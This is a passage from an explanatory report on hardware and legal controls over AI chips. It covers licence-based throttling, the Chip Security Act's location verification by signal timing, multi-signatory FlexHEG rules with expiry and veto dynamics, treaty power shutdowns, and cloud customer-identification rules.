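O'Gara and colleagues discuss meters, licences and throttling as general parts of hardware controls, and NVIDIA's system has a simple software version of each. Its meter is a clock that counts from boot, whereas Petrie's embedded design counts operations. NVIDIA's 20 minutes therefore pass even when the machine is idle.

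Intel's On Demand programme is a second commercial case. Intel launched it with its server processors in early 2023 and charged customers to switch on circuits already built into the chip, such as those that speed up encryption or data compression. Without the licence, these circuits stayed off, but the rest of the processor worked normally.

In the pay-once version of the scheme, customers did not have to renew, so a later failure of Intel's servers could not take a feature away. But a permanent licence is no use to an authoriser who may want to withdraw permission. A control on AI chips could also license features separately, for example by leaving ordinary computing open and requiring renewable licences only for the fast links that join thousands of chips into a training cluster. That would restrict very large training runs without the chip having to detect them.

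### Users who want to evade

NVIDIA's system protects revenue from customers who are mostly honest. If one of them uses a virtual GPU for a day without paying, NVIDIA loses a small fee and can bill for it later. A missed violation is much harder to remedy if the control is meant to prevent a dangerous training run, because billing the developer later would not recover the finished model.

The 20-minute free period is short for a single machine, about 1/6,500 of a 90-day training run. However, the countdown starts at boot, so each restart brings another 20 minutes unless the count carries over between sessions. Big clusters can need ten minutes to get going again after a restart, but a determined user might put up with that. Preventing these repeated extensions would take a record that the owner can't erase, like the fuses in Petrie's firmware design.

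A bigger weakness is that the check is software on a machine the customer controls, and the customer may control the licence server too. NVIDIA's on-premises servers have no connection to its licensing portal, and since version 3.4 the file that authorises them is valid for three years from the download. If NVIDIA wanted to cut off such a customer, the local server might go on lending licences for most of that time. On Petrie's chips with seven-day licences, the same decision would take effect within a week of full-speed work. NVIDIA says it has also lengthened the life of the token that a new machine uses to find its server, from 30 days to six months and then to 12 years. Long-lived credentials suit a vendor because they save customers trouble, but they don't suit a regulator who may need to act quickly.

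The check also misses the largest users. NVIDIA's software enforces the AI licence on virtual machines, so a company that trains a model directly on its own physical servers never faces the countdown.

A regulator could still add the steps to a tamper-resistant control, so that the owner could not reset the sequence. But the warning would also reach operators who have lost permission, and they could use the remaining computation to finish training a model.

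## Chips that report their location but keep running

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to check where their exported AI chips are and report any that seem to be in the wrong place. The chips would keep working whatever the check found, so the control would always fail open, and people would have to step in afterwards to stop any of them. By contrast, Petrie's chips halt without a fresh licence, and NVIDIA's virtual GPUs slow down.

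The bill is meant to curb smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that American authorities recently arrested a man on suspicion of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

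### What the bill requires

The version of the bill that reached US Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers. Location verification means estimating where a chip is, usually from how long it takes to answer signals from servers at known places. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

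The House Foreign Affairs Committee loosened these terms in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives Commerce up to a year. Each exported chip would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted it, as far as is practicable with the techniques available when the law passes. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a series of periodic audits at the buyer's site. If Commerce accepts audits, a company could therefore comply without its chips sending a signal. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic" because owners who know when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. She notes that nuclear inspectors come at random or at very short notice.

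The bill's supporters stress a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing makes it work only in permitted places. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, quotes the clause and describes it as a ban. But the quoted words only limit what the government can demand under this law, and do not forbid a chip maker to add a kill switch voluntarily. The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and a later Congress could act on that study.

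The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, the latest step listed in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Neither full chamber has voted on it as a separate bill. Its supporters have instead tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, although the version the House passed had no comparable chip rules (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed to include it. The text changed little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By 5 December Congress had neither published nor passed the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

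### Distance from delay

Suppose a chip should be in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted "landmark" server in the city sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that identifies the chip and returns it, and the server measures the delay. The signal has to go there and back and can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay.

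If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. Any reply within 12 milliseconds proves that the chip is not on Hainan or anywhere further north in China. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a reply from Hainan over fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds. A verifier could use the fibre speed to calculate a smaller radius, but a chip using a faster radio link could be outside it.

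Errors in this measurement can only make the chip look further away than it is, whether they come from detours in the cable, a busy router or slow signing by the chip. A verifier can therefore send many signals and keep the fastest reply, which may prove that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the chip may be in China or may just have a poor connection.

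The method is hard to fake because no one can make a reply travel faster than light, whereas a satellite receiver will accept a false signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates it as much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. The method is secure only while the private key stays inside the chip, because anyone with a copy could reply from anywhere. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald points out that modern GPUs can already prove their identity with such a key.

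The circle is less useful when a border is close. The Chinese border is about 140 kilometres from Hanoi, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark in Hanoi in less than 0.9 milliseconds to prove it had not crossed. Singapore and Malaysia are so close together that no practical measurement could show which of them a chip was in. The CAIS Action Fund gives the accuracy as about 50 miles. Under the strict light-speed bound, that requires a reply in about half a millisecond, so the landmark must be quite near the data centre.

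Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal timing with inspections in person, by post and by video, and with inventory software. According to Tavenner's interview with one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, only signal timing and physical inspections met all four of the team's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then modelled the costs in more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. Nobody has yet tested this by timing signals to millions of chips. Feldgoise also said that signal timing has serious limitations and recommended following it up with physical inspections.

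A chip can also serve a forbidden user without moving. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Its replies would be equally fast either way. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on such rentals in November 2026.

### A chip that does not reply

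A smuggled chip will probably send no reply, but a lawful chip may also be silent because it is in a warehouse, on a ship, cut off from the network or broken. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that signal timing reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored before installation. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet on purpose.

Suppose smugglers have diverted 100 of 10,000 exported chips, all the diverted chips are silent, and 1% of the lawful ones are silent on any given day. There are then 100 diverted and 99 lawful silent chips, so the probability that a silent chip has been diverted is 100/199, or about 50%. If 5% of the lawful chips are silent, that is 495 chips, and the probability falls to 17%. If 0.1% are silent, that is about ten chips, and the probability rises to 91%.

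The share of diverted chips matters just as much. An NVIDIA spokesperson, in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, estimated from recent court cases that less than 0.5% of chips are diverted. If 0.5% of chips are diverted and 1% of lawful chips are silent, a silent chip has about a one-third chance of being diverted. If 2% are diverted, the chance is about two-thirds. The relevant share could well be higher than NVIDIA's figure, because court cases include only smuggling that was caught and the bill covers only exported chips.

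Waiting a day and checking again helps less than it would if lawful outages were independent from one day to the next, because a chip that was in a warehouse yesterday is probably still there today. With independent outages and 1% lawful silence, only one lawful chip in 10,000 would be silent two days running, and the probability of diversion would rise from 50% to 99%. The last two columns of the table instead assume that nine in ten lawful chips that are silent on one day are still silent on the next.

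| Lawful chips silent on a given day | Probability of diversion after one silent day | After two, if outages are independent | After two, if outages last | After 30, if outages last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | over 99.9% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 53% | 96% |
| 5% | 17% | 80% | 18% | 81% |

When 1% of lawful chips are silent, a verifier needs two days of silence to be 99% certain that a chip was diverted if outages are independent, and about six weeks if outages last. Both estimates assume that every outage eventually ends. If half of the 99 silent lawful chips are spares that stay in storage all year, about 50 lawful chips will remain on the list with the 100 diverted ones, and the probability that a listed chip was diverted cannot rise above 67%, however long the verifier waits.

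Outages also affect many chips at once. If a digger cuts the cable to a data centre with 5,000 chips, they all stop reporting together. Anyone who treated each missing report as independent evidence of theft would be nearly certain that all the chips had been stolen, even though one cut cable caused all the missing reports.

The best way to make silence stronger evidence of diversion is for owners to record in advance, in a central registry, which of their chips are in storage or about to move. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining such a registry with signal timing. If the registry cut unexplained silence among lawful chips from 1% to 0.1%, the probability that a chip with an unexplained silence had been diverted would be 91% on the first day. A smuggler could file a false entry, but it would have to give a warehouse address, which an inspector could visit.

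### From an alarm to a blacklist

Since the chips keep running, the control's effect depends on how people respond to an alarm. The CAIS Action Fund describes a process in which the company that sold the chips would hold the location data and notify the government only when it had credible evidence. A chip's failure to report for a day would hardly qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would handle the government's side. It already gathers leads from trade records, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the main benefit is showing the bureau where to send its few investigators. IAPS suggests following up an anomaly in the signals with a visit or a video inspection, which is cheaper but easier to stage.

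The number of chips that stop reporting could overwhelm the bureau. If a million chips were exported and 1% of the lawfully held ones were not reporting at any given time, nearly 10,000 lawfully held chips would be on the list on any day, though they would belong to far fewer owners. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to an article on staff shortages and licensing delays at the bureau in April 2026.

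Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large NVIDIA customer, shows how slowly a case can move even when it involves a single well-known firm. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and on 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. In the year or so between those two steps, a cluster could have completed four 90-day training runs. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Part of the delay had political and legal causes that no location signal would have changed.

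A blacklisting also affects only future shipments. Chips a company already has keep working unless they need spare parts or somebody else turns them off. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the owner of a Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026, before any blacklisting. It gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power tens of thousands of AI chips, to another customer.

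Refusing exports is also a blunt response, because it usually affects at least a whole company and can affect several countries. In November 2026 Commerce announced limits on exporting advanced chips to several countries in Southeast Asia, including Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Lawful buyers there face these limits because of other people's smuggling. Better location data could help narrow such limits, even if no signal ever stops a chip.

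### A chip that will not start

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill with two parts. The first would have regulators track chips, and the second would prevent a chip from booting if it was not properly licensed under the export rules. He now co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which covers only the tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that next year he will propose the stricter rule, requiring each advanced processor to verify its licence before it goes online.

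Foster's rule would fail closed, but it would do less damage than the figures for silent chips suggest. Blocking a chip in a warehouse or on a ship does no harm, because nobody is trying to use it. The rule would harm only lawful users whose chips are cut off or faulty. A check at start-up also fits the way smuggling works, since anyone who takes a chip out of its approved data centre has to unplug it first. Chips that stay put would be checked only after repairs and power cuts, but this would happen often in large clusters, where Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes.

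Much would depend on what the chip has to prove before it starts. If the authoriser only looks up whether the chip has a valid export licence, a smuggler with good paperwork passes, and the man arrested in October is accused of using such paperwork. If the chip must also reply quickly to a nearby landmark, the check catches more smugglers, but a lawful data centre without an internet connection can't start its chips. The Chip Security Act lets such sites use audits or company certifications instead. Under Foster's rule they would need a licence that somebody could carry in by hand, or an exemption.

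### "No kill switches"

In August 2025 NVIDIA publicly rejected any power to disable its chips, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It was under pressure from both the United States and China. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, cited those calls when it summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less capable chip made to comply with American export limits. NVIDIA denied that its chips gave anyone a way to control them remotely.

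NVIDIA has been more flexible about tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review, according to Infobae's summary of its report, that NVIDIA's representatives privately assured him they could meet the bill's requirements, though they "never put anything in writing". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had written in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible.

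NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, collects data on the health and location of a customer's GPUs. It cannot disable a chip or change its behaviour, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs doubted it would do much against smuggling, because customers install it themselves and could decline. In November 2026 NVIDIA began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud providers that want official partner status. On 30 November the company extended the requirement to some AI-specialised cloud providers outside the United States, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA also promises to visit customers after delivery, but has disclosed no penalties for those who do not comply, according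 to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that a location check is fundamentally different from a kill switch, because a chip with the check "would continue processing AI workloads exactly as designed" wherever it was. The software sees no data or models, and the owner controls it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that officials promised the Clipper chip was secure, but an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it in 1994. The article also expects location checks to be unreliable at scale. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) says the bill would give intruders more places to try to get in, and objects that the defence bill leaves little room for debate.

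These objections are strongest when they concern the data. An inventory of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, and monitoring software can leak. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 banned NVIDIA chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through an NVIDIA monitoring tool that outsiders can often reach. The episode supports both sides, since the same leak exposed the smuggling. Lava could not establish where the chips physically were, which signal timing might have shown.

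The main danger of the licensed chips in Petrie's design is that an attacker could switch off a data centre, which can't be done by taking over a location check. The worst that false readings can do directly is start an investigation of an honest company. But if officials began to refuse exports to a company only because its chips had stopped reporting, somebody could harm a competitor by cutting its connection. The more automatic the response becomes, the more the reporting control resembles a delayed kill switch.

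### What a power to suspend would cost in sales

Opponents of on-chip controls warn that foreign customers will not buy chips that the American government can turn off. This is plausible, because a hospital group or a ministry that depends on rented AI would have to trust that government not to use the switch in a trade dispute, and one administration's promise of restraint doesn't bind the next. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, doubts whether the rest of the world will accept the risk. Trade associations say tracking could also make American chip makers less competitive.

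The evidence is thin, mostly because no AI chip on sale has such a switch, so nobody can count the customers lost to one. China's questions about the H20 are the closest thing to a test. They suggest that even talk of tracking can damage a seller, since the regulator raised them while the Chip Security Act was only a proposal. But China had other reasons to put pressure on NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that China generally discourages purchases of American AI chips, with exceptions for a few large firms, so that domestic makers such as Huawei can grow.

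NVIDIA also has few data-centre sales left to lose in China. Its revenue from them was near zero, according to an August 2026 company statement. US and Chinese restrictions are among the reasons. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Fear of a kill switch may have contributed, but these figures can't separate its effect from the other causes.

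The buyers who matter more for this argument are in countries that may freely choose between American chips and, increasingly, Chinese ones. For them, the CAIS Action Fund makes the opposite argument. It says that if the United States can't tell where its chips go, it will restrict sales to whole regions, and customers there will look elsewhere. The limits on Southeast Asia in November fit this account, and NVIDIA had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business". A buyer in Malaysia might well prefer a chip that reports its location to no chip at all. The first sales figures from the cloud providers that now have to install Fleet Intelligence won't show whether the same buyer would accept a chip that a foreign government can stop, because that software can't stop a chip.

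## Rules that expire when governments disagree

Foreign buyers might accept a stoppable chip more readily if no single government could stop it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would divide that power among several states. In this design, which Petrie and three colleagues published in 2025, each AI chip sits in a sealed case with a second processor. The second processor holds a set of rules and blocks any computation that would break them. A rule might cap the computation used to train one model, or halt training until the model passes a safety test. The processor accepts new rules only if the required states have signed them, much as Petrie's licensed chips accept only a licence signed by the authoriser.

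The rules also expire. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that each chip should have to install a newly signed version about every three months or stop working. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would start with perhaps one month, so that the signatories could fix early mistakes quickly, and lengthen the period as the software becomes more stable. A clock inside the device tracks when the rules expire, and the chip then locks down.

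Rules need an expiry date because owners could otherwise decline to install stricter ones. Owners can still ignore a change until their current rules expire. If the signatories tighten the rules the day after a chip installs a three-month version, its owner has just enough time to finish a 90-day training run under the old rules. Shorter lifetimes mean more work for operators, especially at sites they keep off the internet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests data diodes, which pass data in one direction only, so that new licences could enter such a site without anything leaving it.

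Three months would outlast any ordinary outage, but not a long diplomatic dispute. Faulty rules could also disable chips. The processor blocks a return to earlier versions so that owners can't restore laxer rules. If the signatories approve a version that stops chips from working, owners have to wait for a corrected one with all the signatures. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists recovery from a bad update among the problems still to solve. It also mentions an effort to build a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 apiece, which was not intended to meet all the paper's security requirements.

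### When one signatory refuses

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every signatory has to approve new rules. They have in mind a small group of major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one signature. Requiring everyone's consent makes it hard for one government to use the rules for its own political ends. It also means the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant signatory will accept. The states could vote instead, but Aarne and Petrie expect the major ones to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise write rules that throttle a type of chip used mainly by one country.

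If talks on the next rules fail, every chip in the system locks when the current rules expire. Any signatory could therefore demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie consider this particularly dangerous if a signatory has secretly found a way to bypass the mechanism on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running.

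Their main remedy is to make extending the old rules require fewer signatories than adopting new ones. Suppose the three signatories, A, B and C, have 60%, 30% and 10% of the chips. The rules expire on 31 March, and C won't sign anything until A and B share their best model with it.

If one signature is enough for an extension, A signs and all 100 chips keep running under the old rules. C gains nothing by refusing. But C can still block new rules, so A and B cannot tighten the existing ones, even if they think it is urgent. They also can't use the deadline to pressure C, because C can sign an extension itself. This arrangement favours whoever prefers the existing rules.

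If an extension needs two signatures, A and B sign and all the chips again keep running. But any two signatories can now stop every chip by refusing to sign, and Aarne and Petrie point out that they could use this to make demands of the third. If B and C carried out such a threat against A, they would lose the use of their own 40 chips, which makes the threat less credible. The threat would be far more credible if signatories could limit an extension to particular chips, because B and C could then extend the rules for their own chips and leave A's 60 locked. Under the one-signature rule, A could protect itself by signing alone.

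If all three have to sign, an extension is as hard to get as new rules. If C refuses, all 100 chips stop on 31 March, and C gives up its own 10 working chips to stop the others' 90. This favours the signatory that loses least from a stoppage, which may have few chips, many older ones without the mechanism, or a secret way around it.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Chips still running in April if C signs nothing | How many must refuse to stop every chip | Who gains leverage |
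|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 of 100 | All three | Whoever prefers the old rules |
| Two | 100 of 100 | Any two | Any pair, against the third |
| Three | 0 of 100 | Any one | Whoever loses least from a stoppage |

A larger group makes a majority rule safer. With seven signatories and four needed for an extension, four would have to refuse together to stop the chips. The drawback is that all seven would have to agree on any new rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring fewer signatures for small changes, such as moving a limit within a range everyone has already accepted, which could reduce the number of disputes over new rules.

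### Signing twice

The one-signature extension is also the easiest to abuse. If A, B and C all sign tighter rules after new evidence of danger, C could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for one of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist.

Requiring two signatures would force C to find an accomplice. Another safeguard is for each chip to send a signed statement proving which version it runs. But C could move 5,000 of its chips to a secret site and claim that they can't report because they were lost in transit. This is the silent chip problem again, except that the smuggler may be a government.

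The other states would feel safer if C could prove that it had signed nothing for the missing chips. That is hard because C could have signed an approval and hidden it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that such proof would probably need evidence from every device that holds the signatory's private key.

Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest locking each signatory's key inside a tamper-resistant processor like those that guard the chips. The processor would number everything it signs and refuse to sign two versions that conflict. They leave the details to further research. The backup copies that Petrie wants of each signing key would complicate this, because each copy would need the same protection and a record of what the others had signed.

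A state can also cheat by delaying its installation of new rules. Since chips can't go back to an earlier version, the last state to install the new rules is for a time the only one that can still do what those rules forbid. The expiry date limits how long this lasts.

### The signatory with a way around the rules

Aarne and Petrie compare FlexHEG rules with a looser agreement, in which chips only prove what their owners have used them for. The chips don't enforce the agreement, and if one state breaks it, the others respond by other means or abandon it too. The agreement has no expiry date that could stop the chips.

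The paper uses a simple model of two rival states to judge which rule is more stable. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an uncontrolled AI race is worth W. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p; otherwise, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if W × (1 − p) × q is more than 1. With the paper's example values of W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, q has to exceed about 74%.

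Under the looser agreement, the other state can respond as soon as it detects the violation, so q stays fairly close to 50%. If q is 55%, breaking the agreement is worth 0.74, and a state does better to keep it. Under FlexHEG rules, the other state's chips are still bound, and it may take a long time to free them. If this raises q to 80%, breaking the agreement is worth 1.08, and a state does better to break it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the looser agreement would probably be more stable, provided it deals with the dangers that led states to sign it.

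The model makes cooperation look somewhat safer than it is. The paper acknowledges that a state would usually prefer losing the race to a catastrophe, so racing is less frightening than the model's zero payoffs imply. The model also allows states only to keep or break the agreement, so it leaves out a signatory that follows every rule but refuses to agree to the next ones.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a compromise called binding commitments. Each state locks its own chips into agreed rules for a fixed time and can't release them early. The rules lapse when the time is up, so this version fails open. A state that refuses to renew frees its own chips at that point but can't stop other states' chips. The states would also promise to renew some time before the deadline, so that every state would learn of a missed renewal while the old commitment still holds.

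### What an expired chip may still do

Expiry would do less damage if chips fell back on a baseline ruleset, a permanent minimum that nobody can withdraw. It could allow any computation on a small enough cluster, and on larger clusters only jobs the signatories have approved as safe, such as running a certain finished model. The chips would have to check that their cluster is small and has only a slow connection to the outside, since owners could otherwise link many small clusters into a big one.

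Aarne and Petrie would set the size at roughly what a malicious user could get anyway. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, gives an idea of the scale. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) exempt from monitoring clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They estimate that 16 of these chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft normally allows for training a model. In a 90-day dispute, such a cluster could perform about an eighth of that number.

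With a baseline like this, C's refusal in the three-signature case would stop large training runs and unapproved work on big clusters, but approved models could still answer questions. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline covering most uses other than AI development could make extensions unnecessary. States might also accept being outvoted if they could always fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt a major state would tolerate being shut out of advanced AI development indefinitely.

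A permanent baseline protects users, but its permanence also makes it risky. If the baseline has a loophole, nobody can force owners to install a fix. An approved model stays approved even if people later discover that it helps with making weapons. The baseline's level is also hard to set, because a generous one leaves the signatories little control and a strict one gives owners little protection. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues presented a permanent fallback as one answer to the fear of ever-stricter rules. A year later Aarne and Petrie judged it very hard to build into early versions. Without it, the first chips would lock completely when the rules expired, while the signatories had the least practice in renewing them together.

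### The case for a veto

Some people may not see the power to stop everything as a flaw. Aarne and Petrie set out the argument that advanced AI could affect everyone's survival, so its development should go ahead only if all the major powers consent. A veto would also help states that are behind in AI press the leading states to slow down or share their technology, and would give them less reason to consider a military attack.

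If new restrictions need unanimous agreement, the least cautious signatory decides how strict they are. Requiring unanimity to let the chips keep running instead allows the most cautious signatory to stop them, as supporters of a veto want, but a signatory that wants money or territory can stop them in the same way.

One way to limit the damage is to apply the veto only to chips for developing AI. Chips that run finished models, especially in critical services, would work under a baseline that prevents their use for development. That would spare the users of deployed models, whom a checkpoint can't protect. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, it could become normal for most chips that run models to have no operating licence, with only developers applying for one.

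This depends on keeping development off the deployment chips. Scher and colleagues note that slow cables can largely prevent training, which needs much faster links between chips than running a model does. But running a model can also advance AI if the model is doing AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a veto on development chips alone would slow progress less than it would have then.

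Another proposal is a ratchet, under which rules may only become looser. Owners would install a new version only if it gave them more freedom, so the rules would not need to expire and no signatory could use access to the chips as leverage. If talks failed, the existing rules would stay in force. But the rules would have to start out very strict, because nobody could tighten them later or force owners to repair a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie can imagine such a scheme after a major AI accident. The first rules would ban all computations above a moderate size, and the signatories would then add exceptions for work they knew to be safe. Even so, better training methods could eventually make computations below the limit dangerous.

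### Cutting the power at the building

Governments could also stop chips without modifying them, by gathering them in inspected buildings and switching off the electricity. The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into sites declared to an international technical body. Most large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show whether anyone was training a forbidden model.

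The draft's default depends on what is uncertain. If the technical body can't be sure that chips are not doing forbidden work, the chips "must be powered off", and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This rule fails closed, and some chips might have to stay off until monitoring improves. Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before they start, so either country can block a run by not answering.

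Disagreement about the rules themselves has a milder effect. The draft has no expiry date, and its rules stay in force unless an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agrees to change them. In an emergency, however, the head of the technical body can lower the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If one country objected, a developer who wanted to start a large run would only have to wait a month.

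Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime like this could reliably prevent violations at the sites it monitors. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), they treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that still works when monitoring leaves doubts. Because the chips are in one place, the operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. Of the eight treaty proposals and studies they compare, four include kill switches and three include offline licences, but only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored sites.

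The power switch works on today's chips, and a stalled negotiation does not shut off the power. Turning the chips back on requires no new signature from abroad. Suspension applies to a whole building, so every customer there loses service. However, the draft asks states to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can. This was meant to make inspection easier, but it would also keep ordinary servers running during a shutdown.

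The weakness is that someone in the building has to cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, which decides the hardest cases. If the host country's government backs the operator, foreign inspectors can only report that the chips are still running. FlexHEG rules would stop those chips on expiry, without the government's cooperation.

The United States and China would be especially hard to overrule. Under the draft, each can veto the technical body's decisions, which would seem to include a finding that its own chips must be shut off. Surprise inspections of suspected sites need the council's consensus, and so would disabling chips remotely, if chips one day have a switch for that. That leaves sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack, which the draft allows a state to carry out on credible evidence that somebody is trying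 to build superintelligence.

A power cut also can't stop chips that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. 10,000 H100s could do 10^24 operations in little more than a day, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of chip speed. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. FlexHEG also wouldn't cover chips already sold, because they don't have the second processor.

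States could also leave the treaty, but they would have to give a year's notice and then surrender their large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues discuss two stronger measures, which they left out of the draft, in case a state refused. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or all new chips could need continuing approval from several parties. The second measure would again raise the question of how many signatures are enough. If the United States and China were the only parties, a majority would mean both of them. A one-signature rule would let the departing country approve its own chips, and a two-signature rule would let either country stop the chips of both.

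## Cloud accounts whose owner has not been identified

A cloud provider can stop a computation without a treaty, special chip or inspector, because it controls the machines. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that providers already meter each customer's use for billing and can, in principle, withdraw access in real time. But providers often don't know who a customer is, and they have to decide how much that customer may do while they find out.

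### A default that each provider writes for itself

When the US Commerce Department asked companies what they knew about their customers, the companies replied that no standard set of questions existed, although providers normally wanted an email address and a means of payment. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have made American companies renting out computing power ask foreign customers for much more. Before opening an account, a provider would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and check them until it had "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. If the customer was a company, the provider would do the same for anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter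 of it.

Officials were mainly worried about hackers, who rented American servers for an attack and moved on before investigators could trace them. A 2023 executive order on AI added a duty for cloud providers to report foreign customers whose work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Providers only had to report such a training run, so it would continue unless somebody acted on the report.

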